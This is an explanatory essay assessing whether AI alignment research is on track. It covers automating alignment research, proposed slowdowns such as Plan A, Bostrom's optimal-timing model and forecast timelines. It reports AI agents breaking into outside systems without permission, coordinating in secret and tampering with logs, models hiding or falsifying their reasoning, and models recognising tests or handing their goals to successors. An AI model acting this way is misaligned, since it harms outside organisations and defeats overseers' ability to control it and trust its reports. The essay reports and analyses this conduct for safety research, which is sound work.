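In the worst case, the AI is scheming, meaning it secretly works against its developers to pursue its own goals. Such an AI could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith sees three ways to proceed. The first AIs capable of doing the research may not scheme, developers may learn to detect and prevent scheming, or people may get useful work out of a scheming AI by checking everything it produces and blocking its chances to do harm. He finds the last option frightening and would use it only until developers could rule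 out scheming in later systems.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows why supervising AI researchers could be difficult. Chan and colleagues say that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, set up a message board to coordinate. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Anyone who supervises AI researchers by reading their records would have to prevent or notice such tampering.

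The reply to the circularity objection works best for a weak AI, which is easier to control but saves less time. An AI that could do decades of research in a year would be much more useful, but people would need much stronger evidence before trusting it. Leike plans to reach that level in small steps, but mistakes could add up. If people and AI had a 95% chance of judging each step correctly, and the steps were independent, they would have about a 60% chance of judging ten steps in a row correctly. At 99% per step, the chance would be about 90%. The steps are unlikely to be independent, since one misaligned AI could corrupt the evidence about all its successors.

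### Why people should still work on the hard parts

Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives four reasons for people to keep working on the hard parts themselves. First, the research may still need a lot of human labour when the hard problems arrive. Second, aligning the AI researcher may require solving some of those problems. Third, a race may leave too little time at the end. Fourth, people who have not worked on the hard parts will not know what they need the AI researcher to do, and will be unable to try it out on their own research or judge how well it is doing.

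That weakens the case for leaving the hard problems until AI can solve them with little effort, because the same people will have to check the answers, and researchers who can do that are already scarce.

A race could leave too little time even if automation succeeds. If AI shortened a thirty-year alignment programme to three years, but took only one year to go from matching the best researchers to superintelligence, developers would be two years short. They could make up some of the difference by starting the slow work early, but would have to make up the rest by holding back more capable systems. Carlsmith considers holding them back extremely important even if AI can do alignment research well.

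## How much extra time do proposed slowdowns aim to buy?

Proposals to delay more capable AI range from waiting weeks or months between models to banning it for decades. The length of a delay suggests how long its proposers think alignment needs, but only if they chose it to give the research enough time. Most proposers also considered other factors, such as how long rival governments would keep an agreement.

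### Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a year-by-year scenario of what its authors think should happen. In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree to slow them down, and it arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, says in Axios' *First look* that the final stretch of development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

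AI keeps improving for part of that decade. Companies take several years to reach AI as good as the top human experts, then stop advancing it in the mid-2030s. These expert-level AIs work on alignment until about 2040, inside guarded data centres where people and other AIs monitor them. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes this pause as lasting about ten years, but the dates he gives allow for only about five.

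In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says three months is absurdly short and that he expects alignment to take more than a year. He thinks even a decade probably would not be enough if humans did all the research. In his view, a billion honest, aligned AI researchers who think 100 times as fast as people could plausibly finish in a few years.

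His main reason is that a misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot rely on fixing each fault as it appears. He also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes repeat a training run with a different design. Safer designs may also need more computing power, which would slow training. These are good reasons to expect a delay of more than a few months, but they do not show whether it should be three years or thirty years.

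### Why ten years and not fifty?

Alexander's reasons for limiting the delay mostly concern politics and technology. The first is that the agreement could collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

A country could also cheat. The scenario estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become a serious threat. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until people could train dangerous AI on hardware too small for inspectors to find. Alexander says a long delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

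Alexander concludes that people should get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two, so the ten years are mainly an estimate of how long they could safely rely on it. If alignment is still unsolved by then, Plan A lets the pause continue. In the story, people hand some powers to aligned AIs in 2040, and superintelligence arrives soon after. Alexander says the gap is that short only because it suits the story, and that if those AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure of the next step, he would give them that time.

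*AI 2040* gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk were the same every year, the agreement would have a 72% chance of lasting five years, 52% for ten, 20% for twenty-five and 7% for forty. The figures for longer periods may be too low, since governments might grow used to an agreement that had already lasted a decade.

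### Tens of billions of researcher-years

Alexander writes that once people can trust the expert-level AIs to do honest research, they can put "tens of billions of researcher-years" into alignment. He does not show a calculation, but he imagines billions of AIs working on the problem. Four billion AIs working at human speed for five years would supply 20 billion researcher-years. At the speed Kokotajlo imagines, a billion AIs would supply 100 billion researcher-years in one year.

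The 20 billion researcher-years are the labour that would be available, not the amount alignment needs. They are 200,000 times the 100,000 researcher-years that Dearnaley's estimates imply in total. Even if alignment might take as much as a trillion researcher-years, and people have already spent about 10,000, the logarithmic model would give 20 billion about a 79% chance of being enough, assuming the AIs' work is relevant and correct.

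If this much labour became available, the amount of research effort would hardly limit progress any more. The time needed for serial thinking might not either, since an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do 500 years of thinking in five. But Yudkowsky and Soares object that even centuries of untested theory would very likely go wrong, and faster thinking would not resolve this problem.

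### The alignment roadmap

The scenario comes with an alignment roadmap, which its authors describe as a very rough draft. They wrote it for a less fortunate world, in which a careful company is only 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. It has four phases:

1. **Preparation** lasts until AI makes the labour that goes into AI research about three times as productive. Until then, models are too weak to be a major danger or to speed up safety work very much.
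2. **Mitigation and elicitation** begins when models are capable enough for scheming to be a serious concern. The company tries to prevent harm while getting as much useful safety research from them as it can.
3. **The pause** begins when models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, if they can be trusted. The company uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy and better at safety work.
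4. **After the handoff**, the AIs manage the work themselves, including aligning their successors. The company must keep some of its lead for this phase, so that they do not have to rush.

The paper recommends pausing late because a month of pause produces more safety research when AI can do more of the work. If a company with a six-month lead pauses when AI makes safety research three times as fast, it gets as much done as it would in a year and a half without AI's help. If it waits until AI makes the research twenty times as fast, it gets ten years' worth. Waiting also increases the risk of losing control of a model before the pause begins. A company with a longer lead has time to slow down earlier as well.

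The ten years in Plan A would let people do more before they hand over. Kokotajlo would start by building strong systems for monitoring the AIs. He thinks a couple of years of well-funded experiments could then produce AIs that are honest as far as anyone can tell, though perhaps not in every situation. These AIs would spend the following years looking for designs that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe.

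A company with a lead of a few months would have to hand over without such a design and hope that its AIs found one. According to the roadmap, the most likely outcome in that case is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow Plan A.

### The case for 25 years or more

Some people think ten years is far too short. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one person who had worked on the scenario preferred to stop AI development for more than 25 years. Their second choice was to severely restrict the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve slowly, which might buy 15 to 30 years by itself.

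Another reader proposed that governments destroy chip factories and their equipment. If the agreement later failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them and train leading models again, leaving time to negotiate a new one. The reader also hoped that a world with a century to prepare would become more peaceful, as Europe has since 1926. The scenario's team replied that this might be at least as good as Plan A, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more dangerous if nobody else had advanced AI.

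These proposals deal with the risk that an agreement collapses, but nobody derived the 25 years from a list of research tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) gives no length for the halt it proposes. Dangerous progress would stop until development could continue without risks such as extinction. An open-ended halt suits a problem of unknown difficulty, but someone would have to judge when it was safe to continue.

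The clearest argument for needing decades is that people should first become more intelligent. A reader who made this argument thought alignment might be further from a solution than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. The reader argued that if everyone's IQ were 45 points lower, people would probably never have noticed the danger of superintelligence, so people with IQs 45 points higher might see solutions that nobody can see now. On this view, humanity should wait until it can think better, just as people avoid making important, irreversible decisions when drunk or tired.

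Kokotajlo replied that raising the whole world's IQ that much would take at least 40 years even if everything went extremely quickly, and he thought it very unlikely even within 60. He expected most people to refuse the technology until the first enhanced children had grown up safely, so it would take two generations. He also doubted that higher IQ would make people more careful, since many of those racing to build superintelligence are already highly intelligent.

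His 40 years apply to enhancing most of the population, but alignment research might need only a few hundred exceptional people, and Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested a small team of this kind. Creating even a small team could take decades. A researcher in the discussion thought that altering embryos would quite likely work within about twenty years, and that improving adult brains would be much harder. If parents could first use the technology in 2046, their children would start research in about 2070. A 25-year ban would end long before then, so a ban meant mainly to allow time for enhanced researchers would need to last at least 40 years.

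### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that developers must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. One of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

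Under the proposed law, a company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

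The wait is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster and faster. A 90-day wait between generations would limit a company to four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to six, however quickly each model could build its successor. If superintelligence were five generations away, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 10 to 15 months in total, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add only 70 days. The actual delay could be shorter if people and older models kept working on the next model during the waits.

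Amodei's proposed wait applies to each new model, whereas Kokotajlo was talking about solving the whole problem when he called three months absurdly short, so his remark does not refute the proposal. The wait could help a great deal if developers can find and fix a model's problems within a few months. If alignment requires a theory nobody has yet, a few such waits would probably achieve little.

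### How long is it worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what delay would be best for people alive today, who may die of other causes during the delay. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. If the only choice were to launch it immediately or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

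When people can also wait, the answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). Let *p* be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and *r* the rate at which research reduces *p*. For each year of waiting, a fraction *m*₀ of people die who would have had a 1 − *p* chance of a very long life. In return, the risk falls by about *rp*, and people live the year itself, which adds the small term *m*₁. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while

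*rp* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*),

so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*r* + *m*₀).

With Bostrom's figures for lifespan, this basic version gives the following waits:

| How much research cuts the risk each year | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 26 years |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 20 years |
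| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

In the middle column, the wait is longest when progress is moderate. If research is fast, a launch is soon safe enough, and if it is very slow, waiting saves fewer people than die in the meantime. Bostrom finds the same pattern and concludes that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

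Bostrom's assumed death rate probably makes these waits too short. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die every year. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. At a constant rate of 1%, the nine-year wait for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year becomes about seventeen years. The best answer is probably between these two waits, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

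Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. This supports the late pause in the alignment roadmap, but not the years of slow development before that point in Plan A.

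The model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. Bostrom notes that he set aside how to minimise the risk of extinction, and that a full answer would have to include it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model still carries about a 19% chance of killing everyone. Someone who also cares about the people who would never be born would wait much longer. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances (*full speed ahead*).

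### When extra time is wasted

Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 50%. Ten years of delay would lower it to about 5% if research cuts the remaining risk by 20% a year, but only to 45% if research cuts it by 1% a year. In the second case the delay achieves little, and about 620 million people would die during those ten years, some of whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. Anyone proposing a delay should therefore explain what will make research productive.

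Kokotajlo gives some convincing examples of what companies could do with more time. Companies train models on some programming tasks that the models can complete only by cheating, and companies in a race have little time to find and remove these tasks. Future models may also think in a form that people cannot read, which could be five times as efficient as writing out their reasoning. A company with more time could accept the lower efficiency and keep the reasoning readable. Neither improvement requires a new theory, so extra time would very likely help.

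Extra time alone may not help much with a model that hides its intentions, since ten more years of tests might not reveal them. People who want to enhance human intelligence first hope that smarter researchers would find a way to detect such intentions, while Plan A relies on AIs to find one.

Plan A would at least make waiting less harmful. During the pause, expert-level AIs would work on medicine as well as alignment, and Alexander imagines that they could cure cancer by 2035. If these AIs greatly reduced deaths from disease, the optimal wait in Bostrom's model would also be longer. A complete shutdown would not bring these benefits.

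A failed slowdown could leave people with less time than they started with. Kokotajlo estimates that the world might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power by the time an agreement collapsed, so a renewed race would go faster. Plan A would therefore have countries destroy the data centres built since the agreement began. They might refuse. Banning new data centres from the start would avoid this problem, but would also leave less computing power for safety research.

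Regulators may also be unable to slow AI down as much as planned. One reader of the scenario doubted that overworked government agencies could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If superintelligence were a year away when the agreement began, halving the speed of progress would add one year rather than ten.

Bostrom suggests basing the launch date on safety test results instead of setting it in advance, so that people launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In his model, this does better than any fixed delay, even though the tests usually cannot distinguish a 10% chance of catastrophe from a 20% chance. With tests that weak, people could still launch a system that had a 20% chance of killing everyone. Better tests would reduce that danger, but only if the people controlling the launch were willing to wait when a system failed.

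## Is alignment research on track?

Alignment research is on track if people will finish the necessary work before AI reaches the level at which they need it. Let *A* be the time researchers need to finish the work and *C* the time until AI reaches that level. Nobody knows either, so the answer is a probability:

chance of being on track = P(*A* < *C*).

Suppose a forecaster's best guesses are that, at today's pace of research, alignment is 20 years away and superintelligence is 10. Alignment could still come first, because both guesses are very uncertain. If the forecaster gives alignment an 80% chance of taking between 5 and 80 years, and superintelligence an 80% chance of taking between 5 and 20, alignment has about a 28% chance of coming first. This assumes that the two are independent and that the forecaster's beliefs about each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. More uncertainty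 about either date should bring the odds closer to even. For example, doubling the width of both curves raises alignment's chance of coming first to 39%.

### When both speed up

AI is already speeding up research, so both will probably arrive sooner than today's pace suggests. If the pace doubles every year, *t* years of research will produce as much progress as

(2ᵗ − 1) / ln 2

years at today's pace. Superintelligence needs 10 years' worth and arrives after about 3.0 years. Alignment needs 20 years' worth and arrives after about 3.9. The gap has shrunk from ten years to eleven months, but superintelligence still comes first.

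If alignment and capabilities research speed up equally, whichever needs less work still finishes first, so the forecaster's 28% doesn't change. For alignment research to catch up in this example, it would have to become about 2.8 times as fast each year while capabilities research only doubled its pace. Capabilities research seems more likely to get the larger speedup, since AI has so far done best at research with a clear score, and more of capabilities research is of that kind.

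Acceleration makes a delay more useful. Developers could close the gap by holding superintelligence back for eleven months instead of ten years, if alignment research kept speeding up during the delay. But acceleration would also shrink a lead. If alignment were 10 years away and superintelligence 20, alignment would finish only eleven months ahead, and researchers could lose that much time to one mistaken result.

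### Alignment escape velocity

People may not have to finish all the work before a single deadline. Under Leike's plan, each aligned AI would help to align the next, and people would stay safe as long as they always finished the work for each AI before it arrived. Some people call this alignment escape velocity. It requires *A* to be less than *C* at every step, but it doesn't require a complete theory of alignment.

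Suppose the next model is 12 months away and takes 9 months to align. If each later model arrives in half the time of the one before, and the time needed to align it also halves, alignment always takes three-quarters of the time available. But if alignment time falls by only a third at each step, the second model arrives in 6 months and takes 6 to align, and the third arrives in 3 months and takes 4. Researchers would meet the first two deadlines and might reasonably think they were on track, but they would miss the third by a month.

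The steps may also get harder. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly a researcher at Redwood Research, expects them to stay small, because an aligned model would only have to watch over a successor slightly smarter than itself. Hubinger agreed that this is the main plan and has a reasonable chance of working, but thought the steps would grow because AI capabilities rise exponentially. Another researcher objected that the growth rate depends on the unit used to measure capabilities. The length of the programming tasks that models can complete doubles every few months, but scores that combine many benchmarks rise in a fairly straight line. Neither unit measures how much harder each model is to oversee than the last, so this exchange doesn't settle whether the steps will grow.

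Hubinger worries most that a misaligned model could break the chain even if it couldn't seize power itself. Its developers would be using it to build its successor, and it could secretly give the successor its own goals. Human checks guard against this, and Anthropic still relied on them heavily in late 2025.

### What could show progress?

Failure rates are the most obvious measure, but they depend greatly on what people count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

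Anthropic also searched its own records after Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents among about 481 million records, or one in 120 million. An automated filter found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of those records, and the rate among them is one in 2.3 million. An earlier search found three incidents, or one in 47,000, among 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It missed the fourth incident because it left out some relevant records.

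A failure rate can show progress only if researchers put successive models in the same situations and look equally hard for failures each time. Even then, a falling rate may not be enough, because a new model that fails half as often but does ten times as much work will produce five times as many failures. Barak's research aims to make what *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* calls the "alignment line" steep enough to prevent such an increase.

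Interpretability could provide a measure of progress that depends less on a model's behavior. Researchers have detected deception by looking inside models that they had trained to deceive. Detecting a growing share of such faults in ever larger models would be good evidence of progress, though faults that arise by accident may be harder to find than deliberately planted ones.

Auditors have less to gain from a favourable answer, but they also need a way to measure risk. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce and publish new evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

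Successful predictions would be even more convincing. People who forecast AI capabilities already grade their predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. Nobody seems to do the same for alignment. A company could start by publishing, before it trains a model, how often it expects the model to cheat or deceive in specified situations. Repeated correct predictions would be a sign of progress on what Pachocki regards as the fundamental challenge of alignment.

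### Why good behaviour may not carry over

Passing a test is strong evidence that a model is trustworthy only if an untrustworthy model would probably have failed. Suppose people think a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or not, and a trustworthy model passes an audit 95% of the time. If an untrustworthy model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is trustworthy from 50% to 90%. If an untrustworthy model is clever enough to pass 90% of the time, the same result raises that chance only to 51%.

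Researchers already disagree about how much weight to give recent test passes. When the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic investigated the hacking exercise, both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree over whether training had improved or the models realised they were being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

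Another difficulty is that people can still check much of what current models do. In one experiment, people without expert knowledge successfully supervised a more capable model with help from an AI. Supporters see this as evidence that each generation can help oversee the next. Critics reply that it worked because the people were still better than the AI at parts of the task, which would not hold for a system that was better at everything. The experiment shows that cooperation with an AI can help people judge work they could not judge alone, but it did not test such a system.

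### The case that the field is on track

Some researchers became much more optimistic in the winter of 2025–26. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

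One reason for optimism is that AI learned about human values more easily than people expected. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether it could. Systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, and nobody knew how to teach human values that way. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have some idea of what people mean by "helpful" or "harmless" before anyone tries to align them.

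The optimists also think people will get many attempts at alignment. Garriga-Alonso argues that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far improved smoothly from one to the next. Developers can therefore learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Dalrymple found current models better aligned than he had expected and is hopeful about using AI to oversee AI. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks simple versions of this have worked better than he expected, though people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

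These are good reasons to lower an estimate made when nobody knew what advanced AI would be like. But even a 5% chance of extinction is enormous, and Dalrymple revised his estimate before companies disclosed the break-ins of 2026. The argument from repeated attempts also requires enough time between models to learn from each failure, and that time may be getting shorter.

### The case that it is not

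Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in 2023 that alignment research was not on track. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with at least 100,000 people working on machine learning, and that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were on the relevant team. He found very little research with a plausible plan for solving the problem within five years.

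The field now has more people and far more money, so part of that judgement is out of date. Aschenbrenner also thought the problem was solvable. He did not treat the lack of progress as evidence that it was hard, because the same effort would not even have been enough to build GPT-4. One of his predictions that has held up well is that gradually improving existing methods would leave people unsure whether a system was safe, so they would have to either risk releasing it or block its release.

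Leike and Hubinger are more optimistic than Aschenbrenner was about the work done so far, but both warned in 2026 that researchers have not yet faced the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing when systems reach that level. None of them thinks current models are secretly very misaligned, so more good results from such models would do little to change their minds.

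Hubinger has also become more worried about time. In late 2025 he agreed with Garriga-Alonso that the level of investment in alignment was working for the models of that time. By September 2026 he was warning that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (quoted in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). If AI arrives sooner than expected, alignment research can fall behind even if the problem is no harder than researchers thought.

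### Safe because it is aligned, or because it is weak?

METR reviewed Anthropic's August claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

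The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Anthropic's own rating of the risk had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

This kind of low risk disappears as models improve, so it is not a sign that alignment is on track. In June, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, although METR's tests were too easy to show the model's limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning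 threshold for automating AI research.

That same month, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders think people can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

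The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. The report also gives no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often the companies lost control or how serious the cases were. But neither company disputed the account in its published reply. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic agreed that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

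One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it wouldn't give alignment researchers more time if the companies used those models to build stronger ones. Anthropic similarly replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Developers therefore need to align such a model by the day they start to rely on it, which may be months before the public hears of it.

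### How much time is left?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts only slightly.

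The November change was much larger. It concerned a "superhuman AI researcher", which the group defines roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down.

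Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. If that is right, AI's speedup of research reached this level five months earlier than the *AI 2027* scenario expected. But the estimate is very uncertain, and METR notes that much of its unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would overturn the main conclusion. Another reason for doubt is that AI agents have done poorly on research that has no score to measure success, and a company could hardly dismiss its human researchers until that improved.

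People who plan to hand alignment research over to AI would need to be able to trust it by the time it becomes a superhuman researcher, so their deadline for the handover would be 2027. The deadline for solving the whole problem would be later, because a superhuman AI researcher is not yet a superintelligence. Wentworth's eight-year estimate ends in late 2029, about two years after the handover deadline, though it covers a more ambitious goal. OpenAI's abandoned target of July 2027 might have met that deadline.

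### What the two sides disagree about

People may disagree about whether alignment research is on track even if they agree about how hard alignment is. The table sorts the main disagreements by whether they concern the difficulty of alignment, when AI will arrive, or how to interpret the evidence.

| Disagreement | What it concerns | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can people with AI assistants oversee a system smarter than they are? | Difficulty | Tests in which the system outperforms its overseers at every part of a task |
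| Does each generation of AI make the next much harder to align? | Difficulty | The time developers spend fixing similar faults in successive models |
| Will AI replace human AI researchers in 2027? | Timelines | AI's results on research without a score |
| Will developers have time to learn from each failure? | Timelines and difficulty | How long repairs take, compared with the gap between models |
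| Do newer models behave better, or just recognise tests? | Evidence | Tests that models cannot tell apart from real use |
| Is the risk low because models are aligned or because they are weak? | Evidence | Signs of hidden goals, or their absence, inside more capable models |

Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Both thought the models of late 2025 were well aligned, but Hubinger expects the problem to change once people can no longer check the work. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about evidence, since both accept that newer models did better in the same exercise. A shorter timeline makes the disagreement about difficulty more urgent. It also makes the disagreement about evidence harder to resolve, because researchers have less time to design better tests.

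Some of the disagreement is about whether people will make the effort. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer". Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. In Transformer, he says the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Someone who shares Dalrymple's view of current models could still agree with Russell that the field is not on track, because companies may not do work they know how to do.
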